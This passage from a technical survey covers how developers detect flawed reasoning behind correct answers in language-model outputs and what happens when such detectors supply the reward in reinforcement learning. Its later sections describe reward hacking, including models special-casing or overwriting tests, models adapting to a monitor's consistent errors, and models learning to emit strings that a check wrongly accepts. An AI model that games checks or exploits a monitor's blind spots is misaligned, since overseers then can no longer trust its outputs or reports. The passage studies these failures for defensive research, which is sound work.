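| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.761 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
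| NQ Open | 0.627 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Most of the advantage over HaloScope comes from the vector and the few labeled examples, and the unlabeled outputs add another 0.03 to 0.05 AUROC. Without the vector, the same training on the labeled examples gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.54, close to chance.

The third step requires the labeled examples to be a random sample. Even then, if 8 of 32 are flawed, the estimated share of 25% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the developer takes the examples only from easy problems, the estimate will probably be too low for hard ones.

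Both studies count an output as truthful if it is similar enough to a reference answer. By that standard, all 600 correct outputs in the running example would count as truthful, including the 150 with flawed reasoning. The results therefore suggest that activations contain information about whether an answer is right, but they do not show whether the same methods can detect bad reasoning behind a right answer.

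### From easy cases to hard ones

Trusted-set methods assume that whatever separates good reasoning from bad on easy cases also does so on hard ones. For linear probes, this means the same direction in the activations must separate good reasoning from bad in both.

Some evidence supports this. HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell only from 0.786 to 0.763 when its directions came from TriviaQA instead of TruthfulQA. Park and colleagues' vector scored 0.798 on TriviaQA when trained on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.840 when trained on TriviaQA. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on its own labels did as well on TruthfulQA and grade-school mathematics as one fine-tuned on true labels.

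*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post from the team behind the tampering benchmarks, treats their work as part of the broader problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The team expects tampering detection to be easier than the general problem. One reason they give in their paper is that failed tampering may leave evidence, which a lucky guess at a mathematics answer might not.

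In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under less favorable conditions. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger and compared it with methods that use no true labels. None was reliable across the tests.

In one test, each method had to choose which of two solutions to a grade-school math problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual correctness.

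The easy-to-hard probe did better at separating safe from malicious computer commands. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The higher score was well above those of the methods without labels when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. Without true labels for the hard cases, a developer could not have directly checked which result applied.

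A probe trained to detect flawed reasoning is most likely to go wrong by learning whether the answer is correct. On problems that a model usually solves soundly, few correct answers come from flawed reasoning, so "the answer is right" and "the reasoning is sound" are almost the same label in a trusted set of such problems. The probe could learn either, and the difference would matter only on hard problems.

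*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) studies the extreme case, in which a misleading feature matches the training labels perfectly. It trains several classifiers that all fit those labels but disagree on unlabeled data, then uses a little extra information to choose among them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar approach.

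In the running example, a classifier that checks answers and one that judges reasoning would disagree only on the 150 flawed solutions with correct answers. A reviewer could read a handful of those and see which classifier is right. But if the second classifier merely flags long solutions, and so neither has learned to judge reasoning, the reviewer can discover the problem but has no better classifier to choose.

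## Labeling correct outputs with people and stronger models

The developer can have people or a stronger model read some of the correct outputs and record which ones are flawed, instead of correcting for missing labels. Suppose reviewers read a random 100 of the 600 correct outputs in the running example. On average, they will find 25 flawed solutions and 75 sound ones. The developer then has true labels for both classes and can train an ordinary classifier on them, without assuming SCAR or estimating a class prior. The developer can also use the other 500 outputs in training. This is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples of each class with many unlabeled ones.

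The developer needs the 25 flawed solutions as well as the 75 sound ones. With only the 75 and the 400 wrong answers, the classifier could again learn to check answers instead of reasoning, because the flawed examples would be exactly those with wrong answers. The 25 prevent this because their answers are also correct. They also contain the kinds of flaws found behind correct answers. In the slips-and-shortcuts example, shortcuts make up 10% of the flaws behind wrong answers but would account for about 22 of these 25.

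Expert labeling is slow. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading some 1,300 university-level proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. At that rate, 300 reviews would take about 230 hours. Answers to competition problems are probably quicker to check, but most large training sets still rely on a model for labels.

### A small judge trained on correct answers

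The detector that Ding and colleagues built for *FAPO* learns only from solutions with correct answers. They made it as follows:

1. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote several solutions to each problem in DAPO-Math.
2. The researchers kept the solutions with correct final answers.
3. Qwen3-32B looked for the first error in each solution three times. The researchers kept a solution only if all three attempts gave the same position or all three found no error. This produced a training set of about 85,000 solutions.
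4. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model an eighth of the size, learned to reproduce these labels through reinforcement learning.

The judge gets a reward of −1 for a wrong verdict and 1 for correctly passing a sound solution. If it correctly flags a flawed solution, the reward is

R = 1 − |t̂ − t*| / n,

where t̂ is the step it names, t* is the labeled first error and n is the number of steps.

Suppose a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 4. The judge gets a reward of 1 for naming step 4, 0.8 for step 6, 0.4 for step 10 and −1 for finding no error. A judge that guesses "flawed" and names a random step gets 0.73 on average, so it still gains by finding the real error, whereas a yes-or-no reward would give it full marks for the guess. A correct verdict never scores lower than a wrong one, even when it names the wrong step, so training favors getting the verdict right first and the location later.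 A label that is off by a step or two also does little harm.

Ding and colleagues tested the judge on FlawedPositiveBench, which consists of the ProcessBench solutions with correct answers. People had marked the first error in each flawed solution. Flawed solutions are the positive class.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.2% | 57.0 | 38.9 |
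| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| The trained 4B judge | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4 | 83.3 |

The small judge slightly outperformed its teacher, perhaps because the three-way check had removed many of the teacher's erratic labels. But the difference in recall is only about three of the 521 flawed solutions with correct answers in ProcessBench.

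The three-way check does little to catch errors the teacher makes consistently. If Qwen3-32B misses a certain flaw half the time, a solution with that flaw has a 12.5% chance of entering the training set labeled as sound, and the chance rises to 73% if it misses the flaw 90% of the time.

The full ProcessBench is a less direct test of an oversight classifier, because many of its flawed solutions have wrong answers. Ding and colleagues also include the reference answer in their judge's prompt. This doesn't help the judge when every answer is correct, but when an answer is wrong, the judge could tell from the reference that the solution contains an error and would only have to locate it.

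### Judges that flag too much

Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught nearly every flawed solution, but about three in ten of its flags were false alarms. Ding and colleagues found this pattern in several judges and attribute it to the judges giving too much weight to minor faults. If the precision and recall in the table held for the running example, the untrained model would catch 147 of the 150 flawed outputs with about 65 false alarms, and the trained model would catch 137 with about 20.

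Gemini 2.5 Pro was similarly strict on the 859 solutions that were also given to human annotators. Mang and colleagues report a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 83.2% with sound solutions as the positive class. With flawed solutions as the positive class, precision is 76% and recall is 97%, calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions flagged | Precision |
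|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 44 of 44 | 50 of 272 (18%) | 47% |
| AIME 2024 | 28 of 29 | 8 of 42 (19%) | 78% |
| AMC 2023 | 105 of 107 | 17 of 129 (13%) | 86% |
| OlympiadBench | 118 of 124 | 18 of 112 (16%) | 87% |

Gemini wrongly flagged a similar share of the sound solutions on each benchmark. Its precision was lowest on MATH because only 14% of the solutions there were flawed, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

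A classifier trained on such labels would learn the same strictness. On the 600 correct outputs, a judge with Gemini's overall error rates would mark as flawed about 146 of the 150 flawed outputs and about 75 of the 450 sound ones. The contamination rate would appear to be 37% instead of 25%, and about a third of the outputs labeled as flawed would be sound.

### Rubrics and audit prompts

Specifying what a good solution to each problem must contain can make a judge less arbitrary. Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a ten-point rubric for every problem, using observable actions instead of vague criteria such as "rigor". The rubric must also work for any valid method. For a proof that four points form a square, it might require showing that all four sides are equal and that one angle is a right angle. A solution that shows only the equal sides would lose points, because the shape could be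 a rhombus.

Gemini then used the rubrics to score solutions from 0 to 10, and a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned to predict those scores. People checked 1,320 of Gemini's scores and judged 12 too high and 7 too low.

The trained rubric model detected flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.693. Qwen3-4B with only a list of common flaws in its prompt had an F1 of about 0.55, and an existing process reward model had about 0.38. The best cutoff for the rubric model counted any score below a perfect 10 as flawed, but 17.6% of the solutions that scored 10 were also flawed.

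It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the rubrics, because the rubric model also learned from Gemini, a much stronger model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a comparison with Gemini as a direct judge would have been too expensive, at about 200 calls per problem. That estimate assumes a separate call for every step. Judging each whole solution once would take about ten calls per problem.

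*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general audit prompt instead of separate rubrics. The prompt instructs Claude to look for guessing, skipped steps, logical and arithmetic errors, and misused theorems, to ignore minor wording issues, and to name the earliest flawed step and the type of error. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the correct answers in a sample of 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

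Ye and colleagues used these verdicts to test a cheaper filter, which ranks correct solutions by the average score a process reward model gives their steps. Solutions with only one step, or with 30 or more, are ranked last. Dropping the lower half removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, compared with 50% for dropping half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed, and nearly two-thirds of the discarded ones were sound. This may be acceptable when new solutions take little compute to generate, but the filter is too weak to supply labels for an oversight classifier.

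### Choosing which outputs to label

Labeling random outputs wastes effort on cases that the classifier already handles well. Active learning sends only the uncertain ones to the labeler. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, measured uncertainty with a process reward model that has many output layers, or heads, on a shared network. Each head gives its own probability that a step is correct, and the method works as follows:

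1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the heads' probabilities for each step, up to the first step that the model considers wrong.
2. Select the solution if the mean for any of these steps lies between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation exceeds 0.005.
3. Have a stronger model, QwQ-32B, label the selected solutions.
4. Train on these solutions and skip the rest.

For example, a step with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.002 needs no label. If the mean were 0.80, or the standard deviation across heads were 0.02, the whole solution would go to the labeler.

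On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method needed half as many labels to match the ProcessBench score of training on the full pool. From a second pool of about 1.06 million, it selected 563,030 solutions to label, 47% fewer than the full pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 75.0, compared with 81.6 for QwQ-32B, which supplied the labels. In a separate test, training on 256,000 selected solutions also gave better results than training on the same number chosen at random.

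Duan and colleagues did not limit the pool to correct answers, but a developer of an oversight classifier should. The method also misses flawed reasoning that the classifier confidently labels as sound. For example, if every head accepts a confidently worded guess, no reviewer sees it, so the developer should also have reviewers read some random outputs.

Reading more of the uncertain outputs also distorts the apparent contamination rate, but the developer can correct this with weights. Suppose reviewers read the 100 most uncertain of 600 correct outputs and find 50 flawed, then read a random 50 of the other 500 and find 10 flawed. The raw share of flawed outputs is 60 of 150, or 40%. But each of the 50 random outputs represents ten of the 500, so the estimated total is 50 + 10 × 10 = 150 flawed outputs, or 25% of the 600. Unlike the propensity scores in PU learning, these weights are known,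 because the developer decided which outputs to review.

### How well reviewers and judges agree

Labels from people are not perfectly reliable either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, many with planted errors, from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large differences more heavily, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. None of the 20 models tested as judges agreed with the expert grades that well.

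Gonzalez and colleagues found that several model judges were too lenient on university-level proofs, whereas Gemini was too strict on competition answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 higher than the experts did, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. It rejected so few that it could have caught at most about 30% of the proofs the experts failed. A developer therefore can't assume that model judges err in the same direction.

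A more expensive judge may not help much. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight judges matched leading models on pass-or-fail agreement, at 1% to 10% of the cost. Requiring several judgments to be unanimous improved precision, and taking a majority vote improved recall.

Reviewers can agree on most individual steps and still often disagree about whole solutions, because one disputed step is enough to put a solution in doubt. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, pairs of human evaluators agreed on 89% to 93% of their judgments about errors in reasoning steps. In *StepGap* (2026), two annotators had a kappa of 0.704 on whether the evidence supported each step of an answer. If reviewers agree on 97% of steps and their disagreements are independent, about 26% of ten-step solutions will contain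 at least one disputed step. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which examines questions that require several facts, disagreements about whether a step was sound affected 22.9% of responses.

Skipped steps are especially hard to judge consistently. Ye and colleagues' prompt counts them as flaws, although the researchers caution that Claude cannot fully replace human judgment about subtle jumps and the right level of detail. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) counts a gap as a flaw only if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. Suppose a solution divides by x without checking that x is nonzero, but the problem states that x is positive. This could be a flaw under the first rule but not under the second. Both rules would probably exclude the earlier solution that found a sum of 17 without showing that no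 larger sum was possible.

Rubrics can also lead graders to reject valid reasoning. Experts evaluating *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, used a rubric for each question and marked a valid step as incorrect if it was more detailed than the matching rubric item.

Having two people grade the same solutions at least shows where they disagree. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions, and the researchers flagged differences of more than one point. However, the experts could consult an AI-generated judgment, which may have made their grades more similar to each other and to those of model judges.

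Labelers can also agree and still miss shortcuts that leave no sign in the text, such as a copied hint followed by a flawless derivation. People and stronger models would both label these solutions as sound, and the classifier would learn to do the same.

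## What happens when the classifier supplies the training reward

A classifier's mistakes on a fixed set of outputs affect only the outputs it misjudges, but when a developer uses its verdicts as a training reward, the mistakes also change what the model writes next. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, so the model writes more of whatever the classifier wrongly approves.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs use a shortcut that the classifier always approves, while it approves only half of the honest attempts. After each round, the developer trains the model so that its next outputs have the same mix as the approved ones. The odds of a shortcut then double every round. If honest attempts don't improve, shortcuts make up 24% of outputs after five rounds and 91% after ten. In a fixed dataset, the same classifier error would affect only 1% of outputs.

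### Cheating after training on honest outputs

Even a training set with no bad outputs can make a model worse. As ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a model can cheat more after training only on honest solutions. They used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as cheating. The experiment had three steps:

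1. Have GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, and remove any remaining cheats. A judging model did most of the filtering, and the researchers caught two or three more cheats by hand. This left 146 solutions.
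3. Train GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt.

The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the model cheated less than before.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one problem, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to pass this test, then wrote a correct program anyway. Training on that solution reinforces the thought of cheating along with the honest code.

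Training on the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers did not train on the programs without the reasoning, so they have not isolated the cause, and they doubt that this mechanism explains cheating by leading models. Still, a classifier that read only the final programs would have approved all 146.

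### Positive-unlabeled reward models

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied the PU loss to reward models for robots. Its positive class is success, whereas the convention for detecting flawed reasoning is to treat the flawed examples as positive.

Generative adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from a learning agent's attempts, and rewards the agent for attempts that look like the expert's. This works early on, when nearly all attempts fail. Once the agent often succeeds, the classifier can separate the two groups only by using irrelevant details, such as the lighting. It then gives low rewards whatever the agent does.

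Xu and Denil therefore treat the demonstrations as labeled successes and the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. They train the classifier with the non-negative estimator (nnPU), where the class prior is now the share of attempts that succeed.

They also use the method to limit errors in a reward model trained on human ratings. Such a model can greatly overestimate the reward in situations that nobody has rated. They train a second classifier to identify where the reward model is reliable, using the rated situations as labeled positives and the agent's experience as unlabeled data. The agent gets the predicted reward if this classifier's score is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. For reasoning, a developer could withhold reward from solutions unlike any that reviewers have checked, although this would also discourage valid but unusual ones.

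On a standard benchmark and two robot manipulation tasks, the PU version beat a strengthened form of imitation learning by a large margin. But the developer still has to choose the class prior. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) sets it to 0.5 throughout, but it uses recorded attempts, so the true share of successes at least stays constant. If an agent improves from 10% to 90% success during training, a fixed value of 0.5 is five times the true value at the start and just over half of it at the end.

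### Penalizing flawed-but-correct solutions

Ding and colleagues use their detector of flawed solutions to adjust the ordinary reward for correct answers. Under *FAPO*, the reward is

- 1 if the answer is correct and the detector finds no flaw,
- 1 − λ if the answer is correct but the detector finds a flaw,
- −1 if the answer is wrong.

The default is λ = 1, so a flawed-but-correct solution gets 0.

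A reward of 0 can encourage or discourage a solution, depending on the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard RLVR algorithm, samples several solutions per problem and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

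With λ = 1, the average reward is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong ones. FAPO therefore encourages flawed solutions while wrong ones outnumber sound ones, and discourages them once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight solutions, assuming the detector makes no mistakes.

| Kind of solution | 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong: ordinary reward | Same group: FAPO | 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong: ordinary reward | Same group: FAPO |
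|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.29 | 2.12 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Flawed but correct | 1.29 | 0.71 | 0.38 | −0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.77 | −0.71 | −2.65 | −2.12 |

For other values of λ, the effect changes when the ratio of sound to wrong solutions passes 2/λ − 1. Ding and colleagues want flawed solutions to help at first, because they lead the model to correct answers it can't yet derive. An early trial involved punishing flawed solutions like wrong ones from the start. The model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary training, but ended up better.

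The running example, with 450 sound solutions and 400 wrong ones, is just past the default switching point. But GRPO compares each solution only with others to the same problem. If a model never solves a problem with sound reasoning, its flawed solutions always score above the wrong ones, so FAPO keeps reinforcing them. Shortcuts may therefore persist on the hardest problems, where flawed reasoning is most common.

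With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO raised the average score on six benchmarks from 51.0 to 54.8. The table shows the three benchmarks where Ding and colleagues also used an automatic judge to measure flawed reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of correct answers, ordinary reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
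| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The judge was Qwen3-32B, which had also labeled the detector's training data. Some of the decline could therefore have come from the model learning to satisfy this judge. Human checkers also found fewer flawed solutions under FAPO (9 of 60) than under the ordinary reward (15 of 60), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

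A stronger penalty worked better in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The score was 32.1 without a penalty, 34.6 when flawed solutions got a reward of 1/3, 36.8 at the default of 0, and 39.6 at −1/3. (These rewards follow from the formula for the switching point. Ding and colleagues' own table lists 1/3 and −1/3 as values of λ.)

The detector's quality also mattered, since using the same model without its detection training led to worse results. Ding and colleagues tried a more detailed reward, the share of steps before the first error, but the model started leaving out uncertain steps and stopped improving.

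### Learning only from failures

Xu and colleagues avoid judging accepted outputs at all. Their method, negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), treats outputs that pass an incomplete check as unlabeled and learns only from those that fail. For a failed output y to a problem x, the loss is

L = (2/β) ln(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ = ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x).

Here π is the model's current probability of writing y, π₀ is its probability before training, and β is 0.1. The pressure to make y less likely is 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)). This is 1 at the start, 0.24 when Δ is −20, and about 0.01 when Δ is −50, so the pressure weakens as y becomes less likely.

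Suppressing failures does not determine what the model writes instead. If all its attempts at a problem fail, it may simply move on to new kinds of failure. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss for each group by

ω = (c / G)^γ,

where c is the number of outputs that pass, G is the group size and γ is normally 1. In a group of 16 with 12 failures, each failure has a weight of 4/16 = 0.25, for a total of 3. A group with 4 failures has the same total, because each one has a weight of 0.75. A group with no passes has a weight of zero. The passing outputs affect training only through their number.

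Xu and colleagues measured pass@16 (the percentage of problems with at least one correct sample in 16) on five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 46.9 before training, 48.9 after GRPO and 52.9 after NOPO. For Qwen3-8B, the three averages were 44.9, 48.3 and 52.1.

NOPO beat GRPO in nine of the ten combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, where GRPO scored 77.0 and NOPO 76.5. The model checked its own solutions there and caught only 8.8% of the wrong ones, which left NOPO few failures to learn from.

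The advantage also depends on how many samples the developer can use. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests:

| Samples per problem | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO is much better for a user who wants one answer. NOPO mainly increases the range of problems the model can solve given many attempts, which is useful only if someone can then identify the correct attempts.

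In the main tests, the models were evaluated on the same problems they trained on, although training used only the incomplete checks. The gain also appeared on new problems. Qwen3-4B's average pass@16 on three other coding benchmarks was 23.7 before training, 29.5 after training on CodeContests with NOPO, and 23.3 after training on it with GRPO.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many of the CodeContests programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Before training, the share was 20.7%. It rose after training with GRPO, as one would expect if the model was moving toward errors that the tests miss, but fell to 16.6% with NOPO.

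NOPO helps less with flawed reasoning behind correct answers. If it eliminated all 400 failures in the running example and the proportions of sound and flawed reasoning among the passing outputs stayed the same, a quarter of the passing outputs would still be flawed. This is because NOPO neither rewards nor suppresses individual outputs that pass.

### How much noise training tolerates

Some experiments suggest that errors in the reward hardly matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems with three unit tests each (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). For each problem, with probability p, they reversed every test result for all the sampled solutions. They then evaluated the model with the correct tests.

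The average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 1 percentage point of this at noise rates up to 20%, and was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. It fell substantially at rates of 40% and above. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

This tolerance has a simple explanation. Reversing all the results in a group reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the average advantage is

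(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At p = 0.2, the signal is 60% as strong on average but still points the right way. At p = 0.5, it disappears.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the two judges differed in both how often they were wrong and what kinds of errors they made.

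*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates the rate of errors in the outcome check from their pattern. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if that probability depends on the problem and the output. Two small models learned to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, under different errors in the check.

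| Error in the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at random on 20% or 50% of right answers, or of wrong ones | Slower training, similar final performance |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower training, similar final performance |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Performance levels off too early |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Performance levels off too early |
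| Accepts any output containing "python" | Performance collapses to near zero |

Wrongly rejecting a format does little lasting harm, because the model can switch to another format and still answer correctly. It is more dangerous to accept wrong answers. A check that accepted near misses was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all outputs then received the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from. In the "python" case, the model learned to write something like a program and then give an arbitrary number.

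The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides only made performance level off, even though it approves strictly more wrong answers.

The two studies are compatible. Suppose a check randomly accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of right ones. The expected reward is then f for every wrong answer and 1 − g for every right one. As long as f + g is below 1, right answers have the higher expected reward, and no kind of wrong answer is rewarded more than another on average. Plesner and colleagues used f = g = p, so the difference in expected reward vanishes at p = 50%. Egashira and colleagues introduced only one type of error at a time, so some difference remained even at 50%.

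A check with a systematic error can give one kind of wrong answer a reward of 1 even if it is right about nearly everything else. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so their controlled tests contained no consistent mistake for the model to exploit.

### Real monitors compared with random ones

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this difference in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests, and penalized outputs that a monitor flagged as cheating. The real monitors were a probe on the model's activations and a much larger language model acting as a judge. The researchers compared these with simulated monitors, which they made by randomly flipping some of the true labels.

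Most runs with the real monitors still ended with widespread cheating. Simulated monitors with accuracies of 70% and 90% matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, both at preventing cheating and at improving the model's programming. With the 90% monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so the model had no incentive to cheat.

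Models adapt to a monitor's consistent errors during training, so its accuracy before training starts is a poor guide to how well it will work. Wong and colleagues also found that frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating better but carried a greater risk of this adaptation. Adding easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, presumably because honest attempts then earned more reward.

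### The errors of a PU classifier

A PU classifier trained on wrong answers makes systematic errors because it misses the kinds of flaws that don't make answers wrong. In the slips-and-shortcuts example, the SCAR-corrected classifier catches all 20 slips behind correct answers but misses all 130 shortcuts, so it is wrong about 22% of the 600 correct outputs. If these errors were random, the results of Plesner and colleagues suggest that training might work despite them.

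Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer that the classifier does not flag, and 0 otherwise. Of the 1,000 solutions, 170 use shortcuts and 830 are honest attempts, of which 450 are sound and 380 contain slips. The table shows the average reward for each kind of attempt. The last column applies the simple model of training from the start of this section, with success rates held constant.

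| Source of the reward | Honest attempt | Shortcut | Shortcuts after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check alone | 0.57 | 0.76 | 48% |
| Outcome check and PU classifier | 0.54 | 0.76 | 53% |
| Outcome check and a classifier with 22% random errors | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.2% |

Using the PU classifier makes the problem slightly worse than using no classifier. It removes the reward for lucky slips, which are honest mistakes, but leaves the reward for shortcuts. The classifier with random errors is wrong just as often as the PU classifier, yet it nearly eliminates shortcuts.

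Combining such a classifier with FAPO would not help, because a shortcut that the classifier never flags would get the full reward of 1. NOPO would not reinforce the shortcut directly. But the classifier rejects 46% of sound attempts and slips combined, compared with 24% of shortcuts, so suppressing rejected outputs would still tend to favor shortcuts.

The developer could retrain the classifier on the model's latest outputs. However, as the model moves toward shortcuts that reliably give correct answers, the outcome check finds fewer failures and so supplies fewer labeled examples of the flaws that are spreading. The class prior also changes, so an estimate made before training becomes outdated. Having people review a fresh random sample of approved outputs avoids both problems, provided the shortcuts leave some sign in the text.
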